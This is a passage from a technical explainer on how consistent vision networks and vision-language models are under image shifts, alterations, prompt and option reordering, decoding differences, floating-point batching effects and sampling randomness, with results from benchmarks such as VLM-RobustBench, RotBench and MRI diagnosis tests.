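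The remedy makes the input more stable but leaves the network just as sensitive. When the selected crop does change, it may move by dozens of pixels, so the remaining changes could be larger than those from an ordinary one-pixel shift.

### The Alias-Free ViT

Michaeli and Soudry instead changed the transformer itself. Their Alias-Free ViT, released in October 2025, is based on XCiT, a transformer with an unusual form of attention.

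Ordinary attention compares every token with every other and converts the results into weights with an exponential function (softmax). Shifting the picture by a whole patch reorders the same comparisons, but shifting it by a fraction of a patch produces tokens with values between the old ones. The exponential of a value halfway between two different numbers is not halfway between their exponentials, so the output doesn't simply move with the picture.

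Attention computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. Stacked for all tokens, they form the matrices Q, K and V. Michaeli and Soudry prove that attention preserves shifts if it has the form

Q · f(KᵀV),

where f can be any function of a matrix. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies one column of K by one column of V, position by position, and adds up the products. For example, the columns (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 4) give 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. After a cyclic shift they are (0, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 1), which give 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 again. The same holds for fractional shifts, because such a shift changes the phase of each frequency by the same amount in both columns and the changes cancel out in the product. The matrix f(KᵀV) therefore stays the same, while Q moves with the picture, and so does the result.

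Linear attention, which omits the softmax, has this form. XCiT's cross-covariance attention uses a softmax but works for the same reason, because it applies the softmax to sums over all positions, which a shift doesn't change.

Michaeli and Soudry also replaced the single large stride with several small ones and filtered out the finest detail before each, because a single filter before a stride of 16 would have removed most of the useful detail. They left out the position codes and made layer normalisation use one common scale for all tokens. They added the same upsampling and filtering as in AFC around each activation function, but kept a standard smooth function instead of a polynomial, so the guarantee is only approximate. Using polynomials throughout reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%.

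They measured consistency on ImageNet with random cyclic shifts. For the larger of their two model sizes, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XCiT | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The smaller alias-free model reached 99.2% and 98.7% consistency. Without the redesign, the larger XCiT was also more consistent than the smaller one, at 91.4% against 83.7% for whole-pixel shifts, but it still changed its answer about 17 times as often as its redesigned version.

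These figures of around 99% apply only to cyclic shifts, and the half-pixel shifts used an idealised method of computing the new pixels. Michaeli and Soudry also tested realistic shifts, by moving the crop and by shifting images by sixths of a pixel with ordinary interpolation. They measured how often each network was still right under the worst permitted shift. The alias-free model did better than the ordinary XCiT, the adaptive grid and three other transformers. One of these was an ordinary ViT with 86 million parameters, more than three times as many as XCiT. Despite its size, it deteriorated the most when the crop moved, though it did better than several of the smaller networks under the fractional shifts.

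The redesign adds no parameters but requires much more computation. Training the larger model on eight graphics processors took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the ordinary XCiT and 98 for the adaptive grid. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slowdown mainly to the repeated upsampling and downsampling, which current processors seem to handle inefficiently.

Built-in invariance did not reliably improve accuracy either. When Michaeli and Soudry trained the larger models from scratch on three smaller image datasets, the alias-free version was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on all three. It was slightly more accurate on all three when they started from the networks trained on ImageNet.

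### DINOv3 and the patch grid

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that DINOv3 performed best at segmentation (labelling every pixel) across different camera viewpoints, ahead of its predecessor, DINOv2. A new viewpoint changes much more of the picture than a one-pixel shift does, so this result doesn't show how sensitive DINOv3 is to the position of the patch grid.

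*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tested that sensitivity more directly. Ercan ran DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the grid in four positions, offset by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all. He then aligned the four outputs with the original picture and averaged them, which would gain nothing if the grid's position made no difference.

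Averaging several predictions improved the results in every setting. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3 and from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2. Accuracy at matching points between pictures rose by 1.0 point for DINOv3 and 3.8 points for DINOv2. DINOv3's smaller gains suggest that it depends less on the grid, but this evidence is indirect because averaging can also help for other reasons.

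Ercan's control experiment doesn't fully separate these reasons. On street scenes from Cityscapes, DINOv3 scored 52.9% with a single pass, 53.2% when he averaged four ordinary whole-pixel shifts and 53.5% with the four chosen grid positions. But ordinary shifts also move the grid relative to the scene unless they are multiples of the patch size, so the 0.3-point difference between the two averages shows the benefit of spacing the grid positions evenly, not the whole effect of the grid. The four passes took 88 milliseconds per picture instead of 21, and using 16 positions added almost nothing.

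*What DINO saw* (2026) reports an apparent exception, in which a cyclic shift barely changed DINOv2's segmentation score, from 0.762 to 0.760. Two variants with altered or missing position codes scored exactly the same before and after the shift. This would be expected if the shift was a whole number of patches, which moves the patches without changing their contents. In that case, the experiment tested the position codes and not the patch grid.

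Neither experiment counts label flips, so they can't tell us whether DINOv3 would improve on DINOv2's 97.6% under random one-pixel shifts.

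## How consistent are vision-language models?

Most VLMs use a vision transformer as their vision encoder, so they inherit its fixed patch grid and its sensitivity to that grid. Later stages can reduce or increase that sensitivity. The connector may lose details that the encoder kept. The language model combines the remaining visual information with what it learned from text, and it may produce a default answer when the image provides little information.

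A VLM's answer also depends on the prompt, which an image classifier doesn't have. The prompt contains the question, often a list of options, and an instruction about the form of the reply. Because the VLM reads the options one after another, its answer may depend on which comes first, whereas a classifier's labels have no order that could affect the result.

### Why fixed options are easier to compare

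When a model answers in free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same answer, and every mistake adds a false flip or hides a real one. Comparing the model's probabilities for fixed options, as Wani and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

These probabilities reflect the model's bias towards particular options as well as what the picture shows. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B classified MRI scans into four types. It gave the type FLAIR a higher probability on FLAIR scans than on any others, but on those scans it gave another type, T2, an even higher probability, so it never answered "FLAIR". A consistency test could easily miss this fault, because a model that favours one option whatever the picture shows will rarely change its answer.

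### Nine models and 133 alterations

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) is the broadest test of altered pictures. It uses 49 kinds of alteration, 42 of them at three strengths and 7 that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly ask what a picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require professional-level knowledge and offer ten options each. On unaltered pictures, they got 85% to 91% of the MMBench questions and 31% to 42% of the MMMU-Pro questions right.

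Saxena and colleagues count a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong, so their flip rates leave out corrections and changes between wrong answers. On MMBench, four of the models had these rates:

| Model | Glass blur, weakest | Enlarging, strongest | Elastic warping, strongest | Darkening, strongest | JPEG compression, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6% | 32.4% | 29.1% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
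| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.4% | 34.7% | 32.0% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 7.9% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.2% | 35.8% | 26.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 36.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B on enlarged pictures. This higher figure is probably a share of only the questions that the model answered correctly at first. Those were 90.2% of all questions, and 32.4% of all questions is about 36% of them.

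Averaged over the models and all the alterations at their strongest setting, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. At the weakest setting, the figures were 1.8% and 1.1%.

### How spatial is the fragility?

Saxena and colleagues conclude from such results that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The models are robust to changes in colour, brightness and compression, but not to changes that move or resample the pixels. The researchers suspect that these changes cause errors because the contents of the image patches no longer match the patterns that the encoder learned.

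They call a drop in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points catastrophic. On MMBench, such drops occurred in 58 of the 1,197 combinations of a model and a setting. Nine spatial and resampling alterations account for 38 of the 58, though they make up a fifth of the settings.

The results for individual models show that at least 37 of the 38 cases come from enlarging the picture, warping it elastically, pixelating it, or blurring it as if the lens had zoomed during the exposure. Rotating by up to 30 degrees, shearing and changing the perspective together account for at most one. The models seem much more fragile to changes that garble local detail than to changes that tilt the whole scene.

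Enlarging is the worst alteration for every model on MMBench, and the hardest to interpret. For the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy fell by 2.3, 13.1 and 28.7 points when the pictures were enlarged by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Enlarging alone removes nothing from a picture, but the published settings don't specify whether the program then crops the picture to its original size. If it does, a factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the scene, and many of the questions become unanswerable. Wani and colleagues, who shrank their pictures and then enlarged them back to the original size, found a flip rate of only 7.9% in Qwen3-VL-2B.

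Mirroring raises a similar problem. Turning a picture upside down made 12.4% of answers go from right to wrong, and mirroring it left to right did so for 9.0%. The benchmark still counts the original answer as correct, but a left-right mirror image reverses the correct answer to some questions about position and makes writing hard to read. A good model should therefore change some of its answers. Inverting the colours, which made 12.1% of answers go from right to wrong, likewise changes the correct answer to questions about colour.

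The weakest glass blur setting lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, and stronger settings lowered them by less. This supports the claim that an alteration's strength poorly predicts how much harm it does. But glass blur both scatters and smooths neighbouring pixels, and the published settings vary only the smoothing. More smoothing may hide the scattering, so the setting labelled weakest may not be the mildest.

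Saxena and colleagues also found that a stronger version of the same alteration did less harm than a weaker one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour, because repeating a run gives the same result. But repeating a run on the same questions doesn't show whether a reversal would hold on other questions, and a difference of a single question was enough to count as a reversal. Many of the reversals could be noise, particularly on MMMU-Pro, where most drops were small.

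Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3-VL family, the average rate of right-to-wrong flips on MMBench was 3.7% for the 4B model, 4.5% for the 8B model and 3.7% for the 30B model. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help much either. The "thinking" versions of the 4B and 8B models lost 1.8 and 3.0 points on average, and the strongest enlargement still lowered their scores by about 30 points. Those two versions generate text with some randomness, which may itself have changed some answers.

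### Steady because the picture hardly matters

Flip rates were lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but the models also relied less on the pictures in MMMU-Pro. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions almost as well from the text alone. Changing a picture can't flip an answer that doesn't depend on it, so the lower flip rate isn't clear evidence that the models handle pictures more consistently.

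The clearest case is Qwen3-VL-4B, whose accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by only 7.1 points, to 31.5%, when it was given the pictures. Altering the pictures changed 2.4% of its answers from right to wrong on average and about 2.8% from wrong to right, so its score rose slightly. Chou and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a VLM can be consistent without being accurate. Saxena and colleagues compared each model with a run without pictures, which helps show whether its answers are steady because it reads the pictures well or because it barely uses them.

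### From photographs to unfamiliar letters

Most test pictures are photographs of ordinary things, which a model can recognise from many cues. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues removed these cues in stages to find out how much VLMs depend on them (*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, April 2026). They used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, along with 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, most of which few people can read.

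A model saw two pictures and had to say whether rotating the first could give the second. In half the pairs it could, and in the other half the second picture showed something else, so guessing would score 50%. With rotations of 10 to 90 degrees, accuracy was:

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 95.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.7% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
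| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.7% | 73.1% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 82.1% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 52.7% | 51.0% |

The task isn't hard for people. Nine participants judged 60 pairs of characters from five scripts without a mistake, taking less than three seconds per pair on average.

A rotated photograph has blank white corners, which may have revealed the rotation. The characters already had a white background, so they offered no such clue. Qiu and colleagues therefore limited their main comparison of photographs and sketches to rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which leave no blank corners. On these rotations, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 64.6% on photographs and 52.8% on sketches, while GPT-5.2 still reached 99.5% and 92.3%. So the better models do decline from photographs to sketches, but the corners or the smaller angles had raised some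 of the other models' scores.

Shrinking the second picture caused fewer errors. When the copy was between a tenth and nine tenths of the original size, all six models scored at least 95% on both printed and handwritten English letters. They scored between 74% and 83% on the characters from 50 scripts. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 99.8% on photographs and 82.6% on these characters.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of meaning and familiarity, and argue that VLMs recognise things rather than compare shapes. The scaling results fit this well, because a printed "K" is as sparse as a letter from an unfamiliar script, but hardly any model failed on it. The characters' intricacy explains little, since it correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = −0.18).

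Familiarity explains the rotation results less well. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored lower on handwritten English letters (68.3%) than on the 50 scripts (76.9%), as did GPT-5.2 (67.8% and 75.6%). There were only 52 English letters, so these lower scores may be partly due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better on the English letters (62.5% against 54.2%), so familiarity seems to help some models with rotation and not others.

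Qwen2.5-VL-7B went against the trend. When shown the same photograph twice, it called the two identical in only 7% of cases, compared with 84.5% for sketches. The other five models answered correctly almost every time.

### A question that changes the answer

The two smallest models in the table are close to 50%, but their answers weren't random. Given photographs rotated by right angles, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every false pair and accepted only 0.5% of the true ones. It answered "no" to nearly everything, so its answers were highly consistent but carried almost no information about the pictures.

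Qiu and colleagues tested whether the wording caused this by replacing the yes-or-no question with a choice between two statements: that both pictures show the same character, with one rotated, or that they show different characters. On the 50 scripts, Qwen2.5-VL-32B then recognised 88.8% of true rotations, up from 13.5%, but rejected 39.1% of false pairs, down from 94.9%.

Accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 65.3%, but the new wording changed many more answers than that. With the same pictures, at least 75% of the answers on true pairs and at least 56% of those on false pairs must have changed. With equal numbers of each, that is at least about two thirds of all answers. The model had switched from a bias towards "no" to a bias towards "same character".

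On printed English letters, however, the new wording raised recognition of true rotations from 6.0% to 81.0%, and the model still rejected every false pair. It evidently could do the task with these letters, although its answers to the original question hadn't shown this. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on the 50 scripts varied only between 73.3% and 76.9% across three wordings, but individual answers may still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

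### Naming the object and noticing the turn

A model can name a dog correctly in every orientation and still be unable to tell that the picture has been rotated, because an object's name is invariant to rotation but the correct answer about rotation changes with the angle.

Qiu and colleagues found that two Qwen models were much better at naming objects than at judging rotation. For pairs of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object correctly every time but judged the rotation correctly in only 59.4% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on naming and 50.3% on rotation. GPT-5.2 did nearly perfectly on both. The naming test was fairly easy because the models saw the upright picture alongside the rotated one and could have named the object from the upright one. Showing the rotated pictures alone would test whether the models can still name the objects after rotation.

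Smaller models can fail even when their encoders preserve the rotation angle. Qiu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to choose among nine angles, given the encoder's representations of a character and its rotated copy. With the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifier was right 83.3% of the time on scripts it had not seen, against 11.1% for guessing. The complete VLM scored 50.7% at recognising rotations of such characters. The tasks differ, since the classifier never had to reject a different character, but the angle was clearly available to the VLM's later stages.

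Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, removed the comparison picture altogether. In August 2025 they released 350 photographs in two sets of 300 and 50, leaving out any picture, such as a tabletop seen from above, that looks much the same whichever way it is turned. Each appears upright and turned counter-clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the model has to pick the right angle from four options. Accuracy on the smaller set, without any prompt to reason step by step, was:

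| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

No tested model reliably distinguished 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones. Niu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o directly whether pictures from the larger set had been rotated clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures rotated counter-clockwise and for 259 of the 300 rotated clockwise. Counting how often its answer changed between the two versions of a picture would make GPT-4o look consistent, because it mostly gave the same answer to both, even though the correct answers differ.

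Descriptions, depth maps and outlines of the objects did not reliably improve results. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task with 1,000 other photographs did not reliably help either. It learned to recognise upside-down pictures about 80% of the time, but whenever it got better at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa.

A voting procedure worked better. The program turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model for the angle of each version, subtracts the angle it added and takes the most common result as the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was then between 80% and 88% at all four angles, including 270 degrees, where it had been 21%.

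The method largely guarantees the even results that Niu and colleagues remark on. The model receives the same four versions of a picture whatever the starting angle, and makes the same errors on them, so the vote is right at every angle or at none, apart from the effects of ties and the random order of the options. The procedure imposes equivariance from outside, as the adaptive grid does in convolutional networks. It takes four runs per picture and covers only the four angles.

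These results predate GPT-5.2, which scored 99.5% on photographs in the later study. In that study, however, the model had both pictures to compare, so we can't tell from that score whether it could find the angle of a single photograph.

### Diagnoses that depend on the order

Medical scans offer an unusually clean test, because researchers can rearrange the model's input without altering any pixels. In August 2026, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues did this with brain MRI scans of 90 patients in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*. Half the patients had a glioblastoma, a tumour that begins in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere. Laboratory analysis of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis.

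An MRI scan is a stack of slices, typically about 20 here. The model received them in order and had to choose between the two diagnoses or answer "unsure". Khoramfar and colleagues then reversed or shuffled the slices, named the two diagnoses in the opposite order in the prompt, or reworded the prompt. They used two types of scan, T1 with a contrast agent and T2. The share of patients whose answer changed was:

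| Model | Scan | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Diagnoses swapped | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | T1 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 14.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | T1 | 11.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | T2 | 21.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1 | 7.8% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
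| MedGemma-27B | T1 | 23.9% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 19.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 48.9% | 57.8% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

With only 90 patients, small differences between the models mean little. GPT-5.4's flip rate of 5.6% represents five patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 11.1%. MedGemma-27B, the only one of the four with special medical training, still stands out because swapping the names of the diagnoses changed its answer for most patients. Answering at random among the three options would produce a flip rate of 66.7%.

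Flips were mostly more common on T2 scans, where the models were also less accurate (46% to 63% correct, against 60% to 80% on T1). When a model's confidence in a diagnosis is low, a trivial change is enough to flip its answer. Conventional classifiers that started from tumour outlines drawn by experts got 78% to 79% right on T2, so the scans themselves don't explain the models' lower accuracy.

Rearranging the slices changed 41 of GPT-5.4's answers on T2 scans, counting all four rearrangements (the other two moved the slices with the tumour to the front or the end). Of those answers, 34 went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. This is hardly reassuring for a patient, since nobody would know which order to trust.

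Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The appropriate answer was then "unsure", but on T1 scans MedGemma-27B still gave a diagnosis for 76.1% of patients, Gemini-2.5-Pro for 58.9% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%. Keeping a diagnosis after the evidence for it has been removed is the opposite failure to a flip, and it would improve a model's score if only the flip rate were measured.

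Answer options have an even stronger effect on predictions for mammograms. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), shuffling the options changed 77% of MedGemma's answers and 57% of InternVL's when the models had to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Most changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so the models seem to have had no firm reading of the image. Qwen changed 99% of its answers, mostly to a "none of the above" or filler option that was not in the original list, so its figure reflects the effect of adding an option as well as changing the order.

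Reordering the candidate answers doesn't always lower accuracy much. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical model with a component that learns to score the candidate answers, and reordering them lowered its average accuracy only from 69.06% to 68.10%. The loss was larger where the options were free-form text instead of a fixed set of labels, reaching 13.1% on one set of questions. These are drops in accuracy, so the share of answers that changed may be much higher.

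## Can the answer change when the picture does not?

The MRI test in the previous section reordered the slices without altering a pixel. A stricter test keeps the order the same too. The tester gives a system the same file and the same question twice and counts how often the answer changes. Since no crop has cut off the cup and no blur has erased the small print, any change must come from the software that prepares the pixels, the arithmetic inside the network, deliberate randomness in generating text, or a change in the model itself.

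A flip here means that two runs on the same file x give different answers, so ŷ₁(x) ≠ ŷ₂(x). This is the clearest test of whether an inconsistency comes from the model's own processing, because a reader who accepts an answer as correct for the first run must also accept it for the second.

### One file, several arrays of pixels

A JPEG file describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns, which the decoder adds up to get the pixels. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that some programs use a faster approximation of this calculation, and that small errors also arise in other steps, such as computing cosines. Two decoders can therefore produce slightly different colours from the same file.

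Differences in how devices decode the same image file can be enough to change a model's answer. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test of MobileNetV2, a small classifier, on five phones with the same set of photographs. The instability across the phones' predictions was 0.64%. It disappeared with PNG files, which store exact pixel values and leave the decoder nothing to approximate. Processor differences should have affected the PNG files too, so decoding is the likelier cause.

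Resizing can introduce larger differences. To halve the row of pixel values 10, 200, 10, 200, nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each pair and can return 10, 10, while box resizing averages each pair and returns 105, 105. Fine stripes could come out nearly black with the first method and grey with the second. This is the same aliasing that strided layers cause, but it happens before the network receives the picture.

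Colour conversion also loses detail. Some hardware decoders use a format called NV12, which stores the brightness of every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each block of four. That takes 8 + 16/4 = 12 bits per pixel instead of the usual 24, and converting back to red, green and blue can't restore the four separate colours.

The researchers behind *SysNoise* trained more than 20 networks with one fixed set-up and then changed the set-up for testing. They tried four decoders, eleven resizing methods, a round trip through another colour format, and 16-bit or 8-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones. For five of the ImageNet classifiers, the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

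| Network | Original accuracy | Worst decoder | Worst resizing | Colour | 16-bit | 8-bit | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.42 | 9.31 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.03 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 3.59 |

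MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost the headline 9.97 points with all the changes combined, and almost as much with the worst resizing method alone. *SysNoise* reports that larger networks in the same family mostly lost less. In vision transformers, however, the colour change affected larger models more, with a loss of 0.46 points for the smallest ViT and 0.93 for the largest.

These are differences in accuracy, so they can understate the number of flips. The zeros for 16-bit numbers, for example, could mean that there were no flips or that there were hundreds that cancelled out.

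A network's sensitivity to the resizing method also depends on which method it was trained with. A ResNet-50 trained with one package's bilinear resizing, which weights neighbouring pixels by distance, scored 76.6% with that method and 72.2% with nearest-neighbour resizing. A ResNet-50 trained with nearest-neighbour resizing scored 76.0% with that method and at least 74.9% with each of the five other methods tested. Training on the jagged pictures that nearest-neighbour resizing produces seems to prepare a network for smooth pictures better than the reverse.

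Picking a resizing method at random throughout training worked better still and kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six methods. General-purpose remedies did worse. TENT, a technique that adjusts the network while it is in use, increased ResNet-50's average accuracy loss due to resizing from 0.75 to 4.67 points.

*SysNoise* does not cover VLMs. Many VLMs cut a large picture into tiles before encoding it, so the rule for placing the tiles is another setting that can differ between installations. The resizing method probably matters for VLMs too, since Wani and colleagues got flips just by shrinking pictures and enlarging them again, although this changes the pixels more than switching resizing methods does.

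### Why the order of addition matters

Two runs can receive exactly the same pixels and still compute slightly different scores, because computers round. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and computes the score for "wolf" as

100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits might calculate the score for "wolf" by adding 100 and four 0.4s. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 four times and ends with 100. If it adds the four 0.4s first, it gets 1.6, and then rounds 101.6 to 102. If the score for "husky" is 101, the model answers "husky" with the first order and "wolf" with the second.

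Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

A graphics processor splits long sums into blocks and works on several blocks at once. It also processes several inputs together as a batch, and the best way to split the sums depends on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes the size and order of the blocks, which changes the rounding. A picture's scores can therefore depend on how many other users sent a request at the same moment.

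Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that language models on servers give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes. The lab was disputing the usual explanation, that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes its reply that a typical run of a language model usually contains no operation that depends on that order, whereas the load on a server, and hence the batch size, varies all the time. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different texts.

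The lab also published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Willison reports that the language model Qwen3-8B ran deterministically with them, and LMSYS built on them for SGLang, a program for serving language models.

### How often does rounding flip a label?

When a language model writes, one changed word can alter the rest of the text, but a classifier computes its scores only once. In the closest controlled test of a classifier, *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and changed one setting at a time while keeping the weights and text fixed. Reruns with identical settings gave bit-for-bit identical results. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size did not change any predicted labels.

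In the most extreme case, changing the batch size with BF16, a 16-bit format, moved 56.7 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. Predictions flipped mostly where the margin was small, which fits the general rule that a prediction can flip only if the scores change enough to cover the margin.

Kasa and colleagues distinguish changes to the calculation from changes to the network's input. Padding, the filler that software adds to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, changes the input. Their GPT-2 classifiers had the filler on the left, so the position number of every real word depended on the amount of filler. The predicted label changed in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real words removed the effect.

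Padding flipped predictions at a wide range of confidence levels, whereas rounding flipped only near-ties. Swapping a JPEG decoder or a resizing method changes the input, not just the rounding, so its flips may not all be near-ties. Padding can also affect a VLM that answers several questions in one batch, though not every design is vulnerable. Qwen3, a language model that represents positions differently from GPT-2, changed no labels even with the filler on the left.

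The number format matters because BF16 keeps three fewer binary digits than FP16, the other common 16-bit format, so its rounding steps are eight times as large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four language models and found that the probability of the top token fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much with BF16 as with FP16.

The available evidence suggests that rounding rarely changes the label an image classifier gives. *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) compares the probabilities that Inception V3, a convolutional network, gave for the same pictures on different hardware. The probabilities differed only after the fourth decimal place. Differences that small can change the label only if the top two probabilities are almost identical.

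*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports no flips in 10,000 comparisons between a batch of 16 inputs and a single input. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Each comparison also involved only one multiplication of random numbers, while a deep network performs many in a row, so errors can build up more.

A low flip count can also be an accident of the test. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that rounding is the same at every batch size for certain input lengths, so a tester who chose a length of 512 tokens could measure zero variation in a language model. A vision transformer with a fixed input size always has the same number of tokens, so its result could be unusually good or bad for the same reason. A flip rate from batching should therefore be reported with the batch sizes and input length.

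Models that generate images are more prone to such changes. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), text-to-image models exactly reproduced a picture when they ran alone with the same settings, but the picture almost always differed when they generated it as part of a batch. Even one changed bit counted as a difference, so a person might not notice it.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size barely changes language models' representations of the prompt. If the same holds for VLMs, whose prompt includes the picture, most answer changes caused by batch size would begin after the model has read the picture, while it is writing its reply.

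Training can make rounding less harmful by increasing the margins. The method in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reduced token flips by 35%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

### Randomness on purpose

Many VLMs also choose their words partly at random, to make the text more varied. The software turns the scores sᵢ into probabilities

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature, and then draws a token according to these probabilities. A low temperature favours the leading token more strongly. Setting it to 0 is the convention for always taking the leader.

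If a model samples a single-token answer, two independent draws disagree with probability 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the draws disagree 48% of the time. At 0.9 and 0.1 they still disagree 18% of the time, although rounding would almost never change which answer is more likely.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, makes the same distinction. At temperature 0, the answer can vary only on items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, while sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain.

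### Training the same network twice

So far, the weights have stayed fixed. Retraining the network changes them, even with the same design and training pictures, because training starts from random weights. A random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, controls these starting weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

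Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks with different seeds on each of two image collections, the clothing images of Fashion MNIST and a set of bowel-tissue images. They compared small groups of these networks and found that at least one pair in a group disagreed on 6.1% of the clothing test images and 3.7% of the tissue images. Like image vulnerability, this share rises with the number of networks compared, so any two of them will disagree on a smaller share of images.

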